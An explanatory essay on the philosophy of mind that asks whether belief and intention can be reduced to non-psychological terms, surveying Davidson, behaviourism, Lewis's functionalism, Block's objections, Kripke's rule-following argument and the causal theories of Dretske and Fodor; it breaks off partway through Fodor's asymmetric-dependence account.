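# Can belief and intention be explained in non-psychological terms? Reduction, circularity and the alternatives

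## What it would be to reduce a psychological notion

People explain one another's actions by citing what they believe, want and intend. Anna took an umbrella because she believed that it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Physics and neuroscience describe the same scene in other terms: light reaches a retina, neurons fire, an arm moves. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether the first kind of description can be explained in terms of the second. A *reduction* of belief would do this by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for believing something, in non-psychological terms. Philosophers have attempted such reductions in terms of conditioning, causation, causal role and biological function. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that none can succeed. Critics call his own account of thought circular.

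### Attitudes and their contents

Believing, wanting, hoping or intending that something be so is a *propositional attitude*. A report of such an attitude names it and gives its *content*. In "Anna believes that it is raining", the attitude is belief and the content is that it is raining. If Bruno hopes that it is raining, his attitude differs from Anna's but its content is the same. The content is what the attitude represents as being so, and it fixes when a belief is true or an intention fulfilled. Davidson's *Externalisms* (2001) starts from the observation that, with few exceptions, whether a belief is true depends on matters independent of the believer, and that whether an order will be obeyed or a hope realized is likewise an objective question. An account of belief has to allow for error, because Anna can be wrong about the weather, unlike a puddle, which also depends on the rain.

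Contents also behave oddly in sentences. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, and both are names of the planet Venus. If Hesperus is about 12,000 kilometres wide, so is Phosphorus. One can swap the names in any statement of that sort and its truth survives, which makes the statement an *extensional description*. Physics consists of these. Now suppose that Anna has never learned that the two are one planet. She believes that Hesperus is shining tonight, and she would flatly deny that Phosphorus is. Here the swap turns a truth into a falsehood, and a description in terms of attitudes and contents, where this can happen, is an *intentional description*. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, give the parallel case of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves: put "the third planet from the sun" for "the earth", and the report of his belief may no longer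 be true. (The word "intentional" goes back to Franz Brentano's term for the mind's directedness on things. It does not mean "on purpose". Nobody believes in rain on purpose, yet the belief is intentional in this sense.)

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), used this oddity to define the mental. He counts a psychological verb as mental when it is used in a way that apparently prevents names for the same thing from being swapped freely. The verb in "He knows Paris" may not qualify, but the one in "He knows that Paris is large" does. An event is mental if some description that picks it out contains such a verb essentially, meaning that no equivalent description lacks the verb. Davidson saw that this test includes too much. Suppose two stars collide in distant space just as Jones notices a pencil starting to roll across his desk. "The collision simultaneous with Jones's noticing the pencil"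 picks out the collision, which therefore counts as a mental event. Davidson accepted this result because he wanted to show that mental events are physical, and counting a few extra events as mental would not undermine that thesis.

The test gives anyone attempting a reduction a rough list of words that the finished account must not contain, including "notices" and "understands" as well as "believes".

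### Four claims about mind and body

People who say that the mind "reduces to" the brain, or "is nothing but" the brain, may have any of four claims in view. Applied to the belief that it is raining, they are:

- Definition. One can define "believes that it is raining" in words none of which is psychological.
- Law. A strict law, one without exceptions, links believing that it is raining with some physical kind, such as a type of brain activity.
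- Identity. Each particular event of someone's coming to believe that it is raining is also a physical event.
- Supervenience. There can be no difference in whether someone believes that it is raining without some physical difference.

Identity and supervenience can hold where definition and law fail. Suppose that at eight o'clock one Tuesday Anna, in Oslo, looks out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining. At the same moment Bruno, in a cellar in Lisbon, hears water running in a drainpipe and comes to believe that it is raining there. Let Anna's change of mind be one neural event and Bruno's another. Then identity holds in both cases. Suppose further that nobody exactly like Anna physically, with the same history and in the same surroundings, could have lacked her belief, and that the same goes for Bruno and everyone else. Then supervenience holds too. (History and surroundings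 have to come in because, on Davidson's view, the contents of thoughts depend partly on things outside the thinker.)

This leaves open what the two neural events have in common. There may be no physical feature, however complicated, that Anna's event shares with Bruno's as a matter of law and that is missing wherever people do not form the belief. If there is none, no strict law ties the belief to a physical kind, and the belief has no physical definition. Rough generalizations, such as that people who think it is raining tend to reach for umbrellas, would still hold and be useful.

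The usual ways of defending and attacking identity theories make this possibility easy to miss. Davidson's example is Charles Taylor's remark that unless a given mental event is invariably accompanied by a given brain process, there is no ground for even suggesting that the two are identical. But a particular event, such as Anna's change of mind at eight that Tuesday, happens only once, so it makes no sense to say that it is "invariably" accompanied by anything. Taylor must have been thinking of kinds of event. An identity between kinds does bring a law with it, as when lightning is identified with a certain kind of electrical discharge. Taylor went on to allow that there may be identity without such laws, and Davidson agreed, but he complained that the remark invites confusion. An identity between particular events is more like the identity of Scott's death with the death of the author of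 *Waverley*. These are two descriptions of one death, and no law connects being Scott with writing novels.

Whether mental events can be identical to physical events without strict laws connecting the two depends largely on what an event is. Davidson takes events to be dated individuals that one can describe in many ways. Jaegwon Kim ties the identity of events to the identity of properties, so that a pain is the same event as a brain state only if being in pain and being in that brain state are the same property. On Kim's view, each identity implies a correlation, so someone who accepts that view will not grant that identity can hold without law. Davidson affirms the identity but denies that there are strict laws connecting the mental and the physical, a position called anomalous monism.

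Supervenience needs more care than the umbrella example suggests. Shagrir points out in *Supervenience and Anomalism Are Compatible* that Davidson states it in two ways in "Mental Events": no two events can be alike in all physical respects but differ in a mental one, and no object can change mentally without changing physically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he recast it in "Thinking Causes" (1993) as a claim about predicates. A predicate supervenes on a set of predicates if and only if it distinguishes no entities that the set cannot distinguish.

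Davidson's best illustration of why supervenience falls short of a definition comes from logic. In a consistent formal language that can express some arithmetic and describe its own grammar, two sentences with exactly the same grammatical make-up, symbol for symbol, cannot differ in truth, so truth supervenes on grammar. Yet the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no grammatical predicate of the language, however complex, applies to all the true sentences and to no others, so truth cannot be defined grammatically within the language.

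Davidson warned against pressing the analogy, since he had no comparable proof about the mind. The analogy does show that supervenience does not by itself provide a definition. That the mental supervenes on the physical is a separate claim, which Davidson assumed without argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*. Some critics go further and consider the claim incompatible with the rest of his position, a charge that Shagrir denies in his title.

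### What a successful reduction needs

A condition is necessary for belief if every believer meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a believer. Being alive is perhaps necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a fern is alive and has no beliefs. A reduction needs conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient. They must not include psychological terms, either openly or hidden in a phrase that seems non-psychological, such as "responds appropriately to what was said".

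A reduction also has to cover possible believers, not just actual ones, and it has to do so for a reason that someone could state. Suppose that only finitely many people ever believe that it is raining. One could then, in principle, write down a full physical description of each of them while they believe it, join the descriptions with "or", and get a physical condition that is true of exactly the right people. Davidson concedes that conditions of this sort may well exist, though he remarks that constructing one might be tedious and uninstructive. But the list would not cover a possible believer who is not on it, and it would not explain why anyone is on it. When Davidson says that the mental is irreducible, he is denying only that there are conditions that meet this stronger requirement.

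### The dilemma

"Mental Events" uses the belief that there is life on Mars to show how attempts to define a belief without mental concepts go wrong. A first try might be that a man has this belief if, when someone produces the sound "Is there life on Mars?" in his presence, he produces the sound "Yes". But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, made the sound intentionally, and made it in response to the question as meaning something in English. One can add a proviso for each gap, but Davidson reports that the patched definition always needs another condition that is mental, such as that the man notices or understands.

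The example illustrates a problem that recurs throughout this subject. An account of belief that contains no psychological terms seems to leave out whatever makes the state a belief, as the exchange of sounds did. But if its author supplies the missing element with "understands" or "means", the account seems to assume what it was supposed to explain.

Davidson acknowledges that his own theory runs into the same dilemma. In "Externalisms" he describes two creatures that react to a shared object and to each other's reactions. Such an arrangement, he argues, is necessary for thought, but it is not sufficient. Stating in extensional terms what else is needed would amount to reducing the intentional to the extensional, which, he writes, "is not to be expected". The other answer is that the creatures must communicate in language, but he calls this unhelpful because where there is language there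 is already thought. Verheggen (2019), in *Donald Davidson*, reaches the same conclusion about meaning. On Davidson's view, nobody can specify what a speaker's utterances mean without using semantic terms, so a full account of meaning cannot be reductive.

Davidson admits that nothing he can say about irreducibility "deserves to be called a proof". He relies instead on a run of failed attempts and claims that there is "system in the failures". On his account, beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only with the help of further beliefs and desires, without limit, so a definition that isolates one of them will always be missing a condition. That is a serious reason to expect trouble for definitions in terms of behaviour. It is a weaker reason to expect trouble for proposals that treat many attitudes at once, or that appeal to causes and functions instead of sounds and answers, and those proposals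 need to be considered separately.

The other side of the dilemma can also be questioned, since not every circular account is faulty. Explaining buying in terms of selling may teach something to a person who only partly understands both, and whether the circularity is a problem depends on what the account was meant to achieve. Davidson did not think that the lack of an analysis made thought mysterious. The difference between grasping a concept and merely following a routine does show in behaviour, he says, but nobody can state in non-intentional terms what the difference consists in.

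### Davidson and his essays

Davidson came to these questions late, after writing a Harvard dissertation on Plato's *Philebus* and working on decision theory at Stanford in the 1950s. He published his first major philosophical paper at forty-six. The strongest influence on him was his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who approached meaning through what an observer could learn from a speaker's behaviour. Davidson taught at Berkeley from 1981 until his death. He set out his views over several decades in short essays that often presuppose one another, and which Lepore and Ludwig call compressed and "even cryptic".

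Davidson's "Actions, Reasons and Causes" (1963) defends the view that a person's reasons for an action are also its causes, and "Intending" (1978) discusses intention. "Mental Events" contains the argument about laws. "Radical Interpretation" (1973) asks how someone could work out a stranger's meanings and beliefs without a dictionary or any other head start. "Thought and Talk" (1975) argues that thought and language depend on each other. Davidson acknowledges in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) that many readers were unpersuaded. He tried a different argument in "Rational Animals" (1982), though he still did not claim to have proved it. He developed this second argument, which appeals to two creatures and a world they share, in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), which he recommends to readers who want an overview, and then in "The Second Person" (1992) and "Externalisms".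 "The Emergence of Thought" (1997) applies it to infants, who start with no concepts and come to have language and beliefs. Davidson argues there that we have no vocabulary for describing the early stages of this change.

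## Defining belief by behaviour and by causal role

Logical behaviourists hold that to report someone's state of mind is to report how that person behaves or would behave. Davidson's example of a failed definition, in which a man believes that there is life on Mars if he answers one sound with another, is of this kind. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel claimed in "The Logical Analysis of Psychology" (1935) that a report of toothache is logically equivalent to some sentence in the language of physics, although finding out which sentence takes empirical work. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle was less strict. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he held that believing that the ice is dangerously thin is a matter of being ready to say so, objecting when others deny it, skating warily, shuddering and dwelling on possible disasters.

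Ryle's list describes a worried skater well, but it is not a reduction, because dwelling on a disaster involves thinking of it and objecting to a statement takes some understanding of it. To get a reduction, a behaviourist has to identify a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and describe both the conditions and the response without psychological words.

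### How the circle arises

On a simple behavioural definition, Anna believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she went out. This fails in both directions. If Anna enjoys walking in the rain, she may believe that it is pouring and leave the umbrella in the stand. If she borrowed the umbrella from Bruno and means to return it today, she will take it even if she doesn't believe that it is raining. We could add that she wants to stay dry and has no other reason to take the umbrella, but she also has to believe that umbrellas keep off rain and that the thing in the stand is an umbrella, so the definition of one belief now contains a want and two more beliefs.

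A behaviourist who uses wants to define belief may try to define wants by behaviour too. Wanting to stay dry would then be a disposition to do whatever would keep one dry. But suppose Anna walks to the station down the open street because she has never heard of the covered passage. She wants to stay dry as much as anyone does, but she is disposed to do whatever she *believes* will keep her dry. The definition of the want therefore has to mention belief, which the want was supposed to help define.

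Ned Block states the objection in a general form in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). A desire for a goal cannot be the disposition to do whatever leads to that goal, because the agent may not know what leads to it. He credits the point to critics including Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts* (1957).

Adding more behaviour to the definition does not help. A skater who believes that the ice is thin will say nothing about it if he wants his rival to fall in, and will not skate warily if he wants to drown. For any behaviour on Ryle's list, some change in the person's other attitudes will remove the behaviour but not the belief.

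The objection rules out defining each belief by its own pattern of behaviour, since behaviour depends on a combination of attitudes, but it does not show that belief is not a disposition. Place (1999), in a chapter on Ryle for the *Handbook of Behaviorism*, still credits Ryle with seeing that most ordinary psychological concepts are dispositional.

### Defining several terms at once

The American philosopher David Lewis, who called himself a "reductive materialist" about the mind in *Reduction of Mind* (1993), replied that if behaviour depends on a combination of attitudes, we should define those attitudes together. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) sets out a general method for doing so. It builds on a device of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who also found a way to measure a person's beliefs and desires together.

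Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, and the detective never explains them, but the listeners understand that they name whichever three people did all this. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who fit the roles of X, Y and Z respectively, then X is Plum. The story identifies X partly by his dealings with Z, and Z partly by his dealings with X, but this is not circular because the story as a whole identifies all three together.

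The same can be done for Anna's umbrella. Suppose that common-sense psychology had just three terms: B for believing that it is raining, D for wanting to stay dry, and M for believing that umbrellas keep off rain. Suppose also that it consisted of four claims:

1. Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause B.
2. Cold water on the skin tends to cause D.
3. Having stood dry under an open umbrella in the rain tends to cause M.
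4. B, D and M together tend to cause the person's hand to close on an umbrella and lift it, and no two of them do so without the third.

Write the four claims as one long sentence, T[B, D, M]. Now replace the three psychological terms with variables, which gives T[x, y, z], and put an existential quantifier ("there is an x such that", and so on) in front for each variable:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This is the *Ramsey sentence* of the little theory. In words, there are three states such that rain in front of open eyes tends to cause the first, cold water on the skin tends to cause the second, standing dry under an umbrella tends to cause the third, and the three together tend to make the hand lift an umbrella. The sentence contains no psychological words. Any consequence of the original theory that does not contain B, D or M also follows from the Ramsey sentence.

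The last step is to define each term as the occupant of its place in the story. For B the definition is:

B = the x such that ∃y ∃z ∀u ∀v ∀w (T[u, v, w] ↔ (u = x & v = y & w = z))

B, D and M are the first, second and third members of the only trio of states that makes the theory true. Anna believes that it is raining if and only if she is in state B.

The definition of B still mentions the state that is in fact the desire to stay dry, but only as y, a state with certain causes and effects, so people can apply the definition without understanding "wants". Simultaneous equations in school algebra are a close parallel. The equations x = 10 − y and y = x − 4 give each unknown in terms of the other, which looks circular. But together they have exactly one solution, x = 7 and y = 3, which contains no unknowns.

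This works only if the theory contains enough detail to single out one trio. Without claims 1 to 3, B, D and M would have exactly the same role, because claim 4 treats them alike, and nothing would make one of them the belief and another the desire. Block gives the example of protons and antiprotons, which mirror each other so exactly that once variables have replaced their names, no one can tell which variable stood for which, although the two kinds of particle annihilate each other. Even with all four claims, the umbrella theory lacks enough detail. The rain also helps cause activity in the optic nerve, which helps cause the hand to move, so this activity fits the first place as well as the belief does. The theory would have to add that the state can also come from hearing the rain, that it can last when the eyes are shut, and much more.

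Lewis's remedy is a theory that includes all the platitudes about how states of mind, stimuli and movements cause one another, provided that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. Some of these are bound to be wrong, so he requires only that most of them be true. There are also too many possible beliefs to give each its own letter. Lewis therefore treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers, and states the platitudes as generalizations about propositions.

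If a neural state occupies the role of a belief, then that neural state is the belief. This follows from what the word means and what physiologists found, without a separate hypothesis linking mind and brain. Lewis allows that the occupant may vary between species or between people. Anna's belief that it is raining could therefore be one kind of neural state and Bruno's another, and both would fit the same definition even if they had nothing else physical in common. This is an advance on behaviourism and on attempts to define the belief by a type of brain activity.

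Block objects that eliminating psychological words rests on a fallacy. Suppose that pain is by definition the cause of worry, and worry the effect of pain. Someone could accept both definitions without defining pain as merely the cause of something, or worry as merely the effect of something, yet that is all that remains once variables replace the two words. Similarly, if x is 10 − y, adding that y is 10 − x gives no new information. Lewis can reply that his platitudes also mention stimuli and movements, as the umbrella theory mentions rain and hands, and that these determine which states the words refer to. This reply answers only part of Block's objection. Even if pain occupies a role described partly in psychological words, this does not guarantee that whatever occupies the same role, described without them, is pain.

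Lewis needs a further premise here, namely that words for mental states mean what they would mean if someone had introduced them as the detective introduced "X". His evidence is that the platitudes sound like truths about meaning. It seems to him true by definition that either there is no such thing as pain or most of what everyone says about it is right. He calls the premise a working hypothesis and admits, "I have not tested it". So the method does remove the circle between belief and desire, but whether the definitions that come out of it are correct is a separate matter. (Whether causal tendencies can capture the rational standards that apply to beliefs is a further dispute, and Davidson's argument about laws depends on it.)

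Lewis did not object to all circular definitions. He thought "red" might be correctly defined as what tends to cause the sensation of red, and the sensation of red as what red things tend to cause. He accepted that no one could learn both meanings from such a pair of definitions, but he did not think this made them incorrect.

### The problem of inputs and outputs

*Functionalism* is the view that a state of mind is what it is because of its causal relations to stimuli (inputs), movements (outputs) and other states of mind. Variables replace every part of the theory except the descriptions of inputs and outputs, so those descriptions must be free of psychological words from the start.

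The umbrella theory deliberately avoids the more natural wording, that a person *sees* the rain, comes to believe that it is raining, and then *takes* the umbrella. Seeing is psychological, and taking an umbrella is something people do for reasons, unlike having one's fingers close on it in a spasm. Block quotes the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, another functionalist, who distinguished "physical behaviour", any mere movement of the body, from "behaviour proper", which implies a relation to the mind. Armstrong held that only physical behaviour may appear in the definition, because the account would otherwise be circular.

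A good first reply for functionalists is to add seeing and intending to the theory as further terms. Variables then replace them along with the others, and only the two ends of the causal chain, where light strikes the eye and the hand moves, need a description from outside psychology. That description doesn't have to come from physics. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* counts any words that people already understand as old vocabulary, so it allows "umbrella", "because" and "it is a law that", even though Lewis considers the last two non-extensional. A reduction of belief needs to exclude only the psychological words.

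This moves the problem to the inputs and outputs without solving it. Anna finds out that it is raining by looking through a window, Bruno by listening to a drainpipe, and a third person by reading a text message. Anna lifts the umbrella with her right hand, but someone else may hook it over an elbow or ask a friend to carry it. These are all ways of taking the umbrella, but the functionalist has to say what the movements have in common without using that description.

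Block develops this into a dilemma. He calls a theory *chauvinist* if it denies minds to things that have them, and *liberal* if it grants minds to things that have none. A definition that mentions arms and legs is chauvinist, because a snake-like creature might have beliefs, and so might one that communicates and moves objects by emitting magnetic fields. A definition that mentions nerve impulses excludes anything without nerves. Block argues that a definition is liberal if it requires only that there be some inputs and outputs, without describing them. A wealthy sheik who gained control of Bolivia's economy could manipulate its credits and debits so that they were related to one another as the inputs, inner states and outputs of his own mind are. The economy would then meet the definition, but Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could not have a mind, whatever anyone did to it.

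He also has a general argument that no physical description will fall between the two. Someone so badly burned that she could communicate only through the electrical activity of her brain might think an exciting thought to send a dot in Morse code and a dull one to send a dash. Her brain would then be part of her output device. Functionalists deny that pain is a type of brain state because indefinitely many kinds of physical state could play the role of pain, with no physical feature common to all of them and to nothing else. If such states can also be parts of output devices, the same must be true of outputs.

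The functionalist could write a separate definition for each kind of creature and join them with "or", but this has the same faults as the long list of actual believers considered earlier. Block adds that functionalists can't consistently ignore these faults, because they make the same complaint against philosophers who identify each mental state with a long list of brain states joined by "or".

Sydney Shoemaker, another functionalist, suggested a better reply to Block in correspondence. Shoemaker would first define belief for people who have working senses and good control of their limbs. A paralysed person, or even a brain kept alive in a vat, would then count as having a belief if the brain could be fitted into a normal body, without changing its internal structure, so that the state in question played the usual role. Block finds this "very promising", but he thinks it abandons common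 sense for science, because there is no platitude about which brains could be fitted into which bodies. That seems a small concession, since Lewis already leaves it to physiologists to discover what occupies the roles, and a definition can depend on a fact that only a scientist could establish. The proposal works less well for the creature with the magnetic fields, which never had anything like a normal human body to be restored to.

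The other option is to replace the platitudes with a scientific theory of the mind and let psychologists decide where the inputs stop and the inner states begin. Block calls this *psychofunctionalism*. If the science is human psychology, the result is again chauvinist. Block imagines Martians who behave much as we do, even watching our films and reading our philosophy journals, but whose inner workings are as different from ours as that similarity allows. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that they have no beliefs. A psychology of all possible minds would solve the problem, but nobody knows whether there can be one. Block argues that functionalists should give at least a sketch of how to describe the inputs and outputs, though he does not claim to have refuted functionalism. The demand is fair, and none of the replies he considers fully meets it.

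### Roles without minds

Even if someone did meet it, we might still worry that something could fill every role without having a mind. This is obvious for a theory as small as the one about the umbrella, since an engineer could build a box with a rain sensor and a mechanical hand that satisfied all four claims. Block makes the same point about a toy theory of pain, which a machine with artificial skin and a tape-recorded "ouch" would satisfy. The question is whether this is also true of a theory as rich as functionalists want.

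Block's best-known example is meant to show that functionalism attributes minds to things that lack them. Suppose the government of China agrees to imitate Anna's mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one simple job. When satellites overhead display a certain letter and a certain signal arrives, that citizen sends a certain signal and has the letter changed. The radios connect the citizens to one another and to an artificial body, which moves as Anna's would. The system would also have responded as Anna would to inputs that never came during the hour. According to the functionalist, the whole system is then in the same mental states as Anna. Block finds this absurd, or at least sees no reason to believe it.

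The system's slowness does not matter, since there could be intelligent beings so slow that we had to film them and speed up the film to follow their conversations. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, wanted to exclude swarms of bees, so he stipulated that nothing that feels pain has parts that could feel pain themselves. This would also rule out the system. Block answers with a story about tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and who imitate ordinary matter so well that a human colonist can eat and breathe what they make. After a few years her body consists mostly of spaceships. Her brain works as before, and it is hard to believe that she has stopped feeling and thinking, so the stipulation excludes too much.

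A more serious reply is that intuition is a poor guide here, because a lump of brain tissue does not look likely to have a mind either. Block agrees that it does not, but points out that we know creatures with brains have experiences because we are such creatures. We have no comparable knowledge about the billion citizens. We also cannot infer pain from the artificial body's winces, because its designers' aim of copying Anna already explains them.

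This is a strong case about pain, but a much weaker one about belief. Block mainly doubts that there is anything it feels like to be the system. He thinks there would be good reason to credit the system with propositional attitudes if the citizens, or a head full of little men, matched Anna in every respect covered by a true scientific psychology, and not merely in those covered by the platitudes. If remembering something turns out to be storing a sentence-like item, and one of the little men has stored the item, the system may well remember. He also notes that two people could perhaps be alike in all their causal roles while the colours that one sees as red look green to the other. It is much harder to imagine two such people when one believes p and disbelieves q, and the other does the reverse.

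Beliefs about one's own experiences may be an exception. If Anna has a headache and believes she has one, the system will be in a state with the same role as her belief, but if the system feels nothing, it has no headache. Someone who holds that nobody can be wrong about being in pain must then deny that the system has the belief, and therefore that the role is enough for belief. Block avoids this conclusion by rejecting the claim that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Lewis neither accepts nor rejects the claim, but he shows that functionalists can build it into their theory, so that no state counts as the belief that one is in pain if it ever occurs without pain.

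A different limit affects beliefs about the outside world. On a planet whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has another chemical composition, someone could match Anna in every causal role inside the skin. But on arguments that Block takes from Putnam and Saul Kripke, that person would not believe that water is wet, because neither she nor anyone around her has ever had contact with water. Block therefore restricts functionalism to states that depend only on what is within the person. A functionalist who wants to define the belief that it is raining cannot accept that restriction and has to include the rain itself in the causal role, as claim 1 of the umbrella theory does. The definition then has to explain why Anna's belief is about the rain and not about one of its other causes, such as the clouds, the light from the window or the activity in her optic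 nerve.

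## Reacting to an object and having a belief about it

Anna hears a neighbour's hose drumming on her window, believes that it is raining and reaches for her umbrella. The hose caused her belief, but the belief is about rain, and it is false. A causal definition of belief therefore has to separate the causes that determine what a belief is about from those that mislead the believer. In "Externalisms", Davidson argues that reactions to objects cannot provide this distinction. If he is right, a creature could react to rain, cows or flies with perfect reliability and still have no beliefs about them.

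### The argument from error

His target is the idea that a creature has a concept once conditioning has taught it to respond in a certain way to things of a certain kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. To believe that something is a cow is to classify it as a cow.
2. Anyone who classifies things can classify them wrongly.
3. A disposition to respond is never wrong. A creature that responds to different things simply has a different disposition.
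4. So being disposed to respond to cows is not yet believing that something is a cow.

Davidson's example is a plywood cow standing among real cows in a field. Suppose a creature has learned to make the sound "Cow" when it sees a cow, and it makes the sound when it sees the plywood one. We could say that it has mistaken the fake for a cow, or equally that it has learned to make the sound at anything with a certain outline and so has made no mistake. There is nothing wrong with a concept that covers both real and plywood cows, and a stage designer might need one. Davidson writes that it takes one mindless disposition to tell cows from everything else and another to treat cows and fakes alike. The difficulty is to explain what happens when someone *thinks* that the fake is a cow, because that person must have a concept that the fake does not fall under.

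Davidson accepts as a brute fact that creatures like us find cows similar to one another. But any set of causes has endless properties in common, and an observer who describes a creature as responding to cows has picked out one of these properties because it stands out to the observer. Explaining concepts by what we find similar therefore means explaining them by our own concepts.

The third premise is the most open to question. If a fragile glass survives a fall, it has not made an error. It was less fragile than we thought, or it landed on a carpet. A faulty thermostat that turns the heating on in a warm room is wrong only by the standard of what its makers wanted, and "wanted" is a psychological word, so the thermostat is not a counterexample. To escape the argument, a reductionist has to find a standard that a response can fail to meet and that does not come from anyone's wants or thoughts.

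Davidson asks for more than the four steps support. He quotes Saul Kripke's description of a child who says "That's a table" when adults see a table in the area and not otherwise, and who has thereby mastered the word. Davidson objects that this child may have nothing but a habit that matches the adults' habit, and that to master the word he must also understand that what he says can be false. This requires the *concept of objectivity*, the understanding that what one thinks may be false because things do not depend on one's thinking them so. Davidson thinks this understanding shows in behaviour, for instance when people change their minds because the new view fits better with further observations, and not because others disagree with them. But the argument from error shows at most that beliefs must be capable of being false, and a state might meet that condition even if the creature that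 has it knows nothing about falsehood.

### Kripke on addition

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a similar argument about arithmetic, which he draws from his reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose that Bruno has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" Bruno has always meant a different function, "quus":

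x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Bruno's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If he meant quus, he should now have answered 5. What fact about Bruno makes it true that he meant addition?

Kripke has two main objections to the obvious answer, which is that Bruno was disposed all along to say 125. First, Bruno's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to give their sum, although addition covers them too. Second, he is disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that he regularly forgets to carry when he is tired, and would then answer 115. If "plus" means whatever function matches his dispositions, then 115 is the correct answer to the question as the tired Bruno understands it, and he has not made a mistake, which is the same problem as with the fake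 cow.

We could say that Bruno would give the right sums if he had unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do. If we simply stipulate that this person gets the sums right, we assume that he means addition. Kripke's answer seems too quick if the problem is only that Bruno's dispositions are finite. Physicists state laws for ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if such a gas existed, and addition might likewise be the best idealization of Bruno's finite dispositions. The objection about mistakes is harder to answer, because the idealization has to leave out his forgetting to carry, and we need a non-psychological reason to treat that as interference rather than as part of the pattern.

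Kripke also thinks that dispositions are the wrong sort of fact, because they determine what Bruno *will* answer, not what he *should* answer given what he means. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," Kripke writes. His own solution appeals to agreement with a community, which Davidson considers insufficient.

### A frog and a pellet

Most reductionists accept that dispositions alone are not enough and look for something non-psychological to add. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to think that such an addition exists. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he wrote that physicists will one day complete their list of basic properties, and that being about something will not be on it. He concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." *Emergence, meaning and rationality* (2014) points out that Fodor hedged by allowing,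 in a parenthesis, that aboutness might merely supervene on other properties. Davidson's view fits this exception, since he accepts supervenience but denies reduction. Fodor's argument gives philosophers a motive for seeking a reduction without showing that one exists.

Philosophers often test their proposals using the example of a frog. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies, and its tongue shoots out to catch them. If someone flicks a small, dark pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too. If the brain state that triggers the tongue represents a fly, the frog has made a mistake, but if that state represents a small, dark, moving thing, it has not.

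On a crude causal theory, R represents flies if and only if flies, and nothing else, cause R. The pellet causes R, so R does not represent flies. At best it represents flies or pellets, and then the frog makes no mistake about the pellet. The same holds for every other apparent error, because whatever causes R becomes part of what R represents. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content always becomes a disjunction, such as "fly or pellet".

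Dennis Stampe, who began the modern discussion of causal theories in 1977, proposed counting only causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes drugs and thick fog, but not the pellet, since a healthy frog will snap at it in good light.

### Dretske on information and learning

Fred Dretske started from the way smoke indicates fire. In his strict sense, a state R indicates a fly only if there is a fly there and the probability of a fly, given R, is 1, assuming certain background conditions. Nothing can indicate falsely in this sense, because if there is no fly, R did not indicate one. Since representations can be false, Dretske needed something more, and in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he appealed to learning. During a training period, a teacher makes sure that only things of the right kind trigger the state. When training ends, the state has the function of responding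 to that kind, and anything else that triggers it produces an error. A frog that learned to snap by training on flies alone would be wrong about the pellet.

Fodor objected that it is never clear when learning stops. His deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains with dogs and foxes, also applies to the frog. A pellet would have triggered R if someone had produced one on the last day of training, so we could just as well say that the frog learned to respond to flies or pellets and is right both times. Dretske cannot reply that the teacher meant the frog to learn about flies, because he would then be using the teacher's intentions to explain content. Davidson makes a similar point about teaching when he says that, from the learner's point of view, the first examples have to belong to what the word applies to, even if the teacher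 has mistaken fake cows for real ones.

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske defined a representation as a state that has the function of indicating something. Such a state can be false because things do not always perform their functions. He illustrated a difficulty for this account with certain ocean bacteria that cannot live where there is much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This seems to be a mistake, but if the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it perfectly.

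The frog's R might similarly have the function of indicating flies, or of indicating the pattern of light by which the frog detects them. Dretske's solution was that a creature represents something determinately only if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting it, because then no fixed list of nearer causes will fit the state. If the frog has only one, innate way of detecting prey, it fails this requirement, so R has no determinate content and there is no fact about whether the frog is wrong. By 1988, Dretske seems to have given up the requirement for representations in general, which leaves it unclear how an innate detector can represent anything further away than its nearest cause.

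### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory disregards how a state came about and considers which of its causal connections depend on which others. R means *fly* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because flies do, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of one connection having led to the other.

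Condition 3 deals with cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating is not a thought about food.

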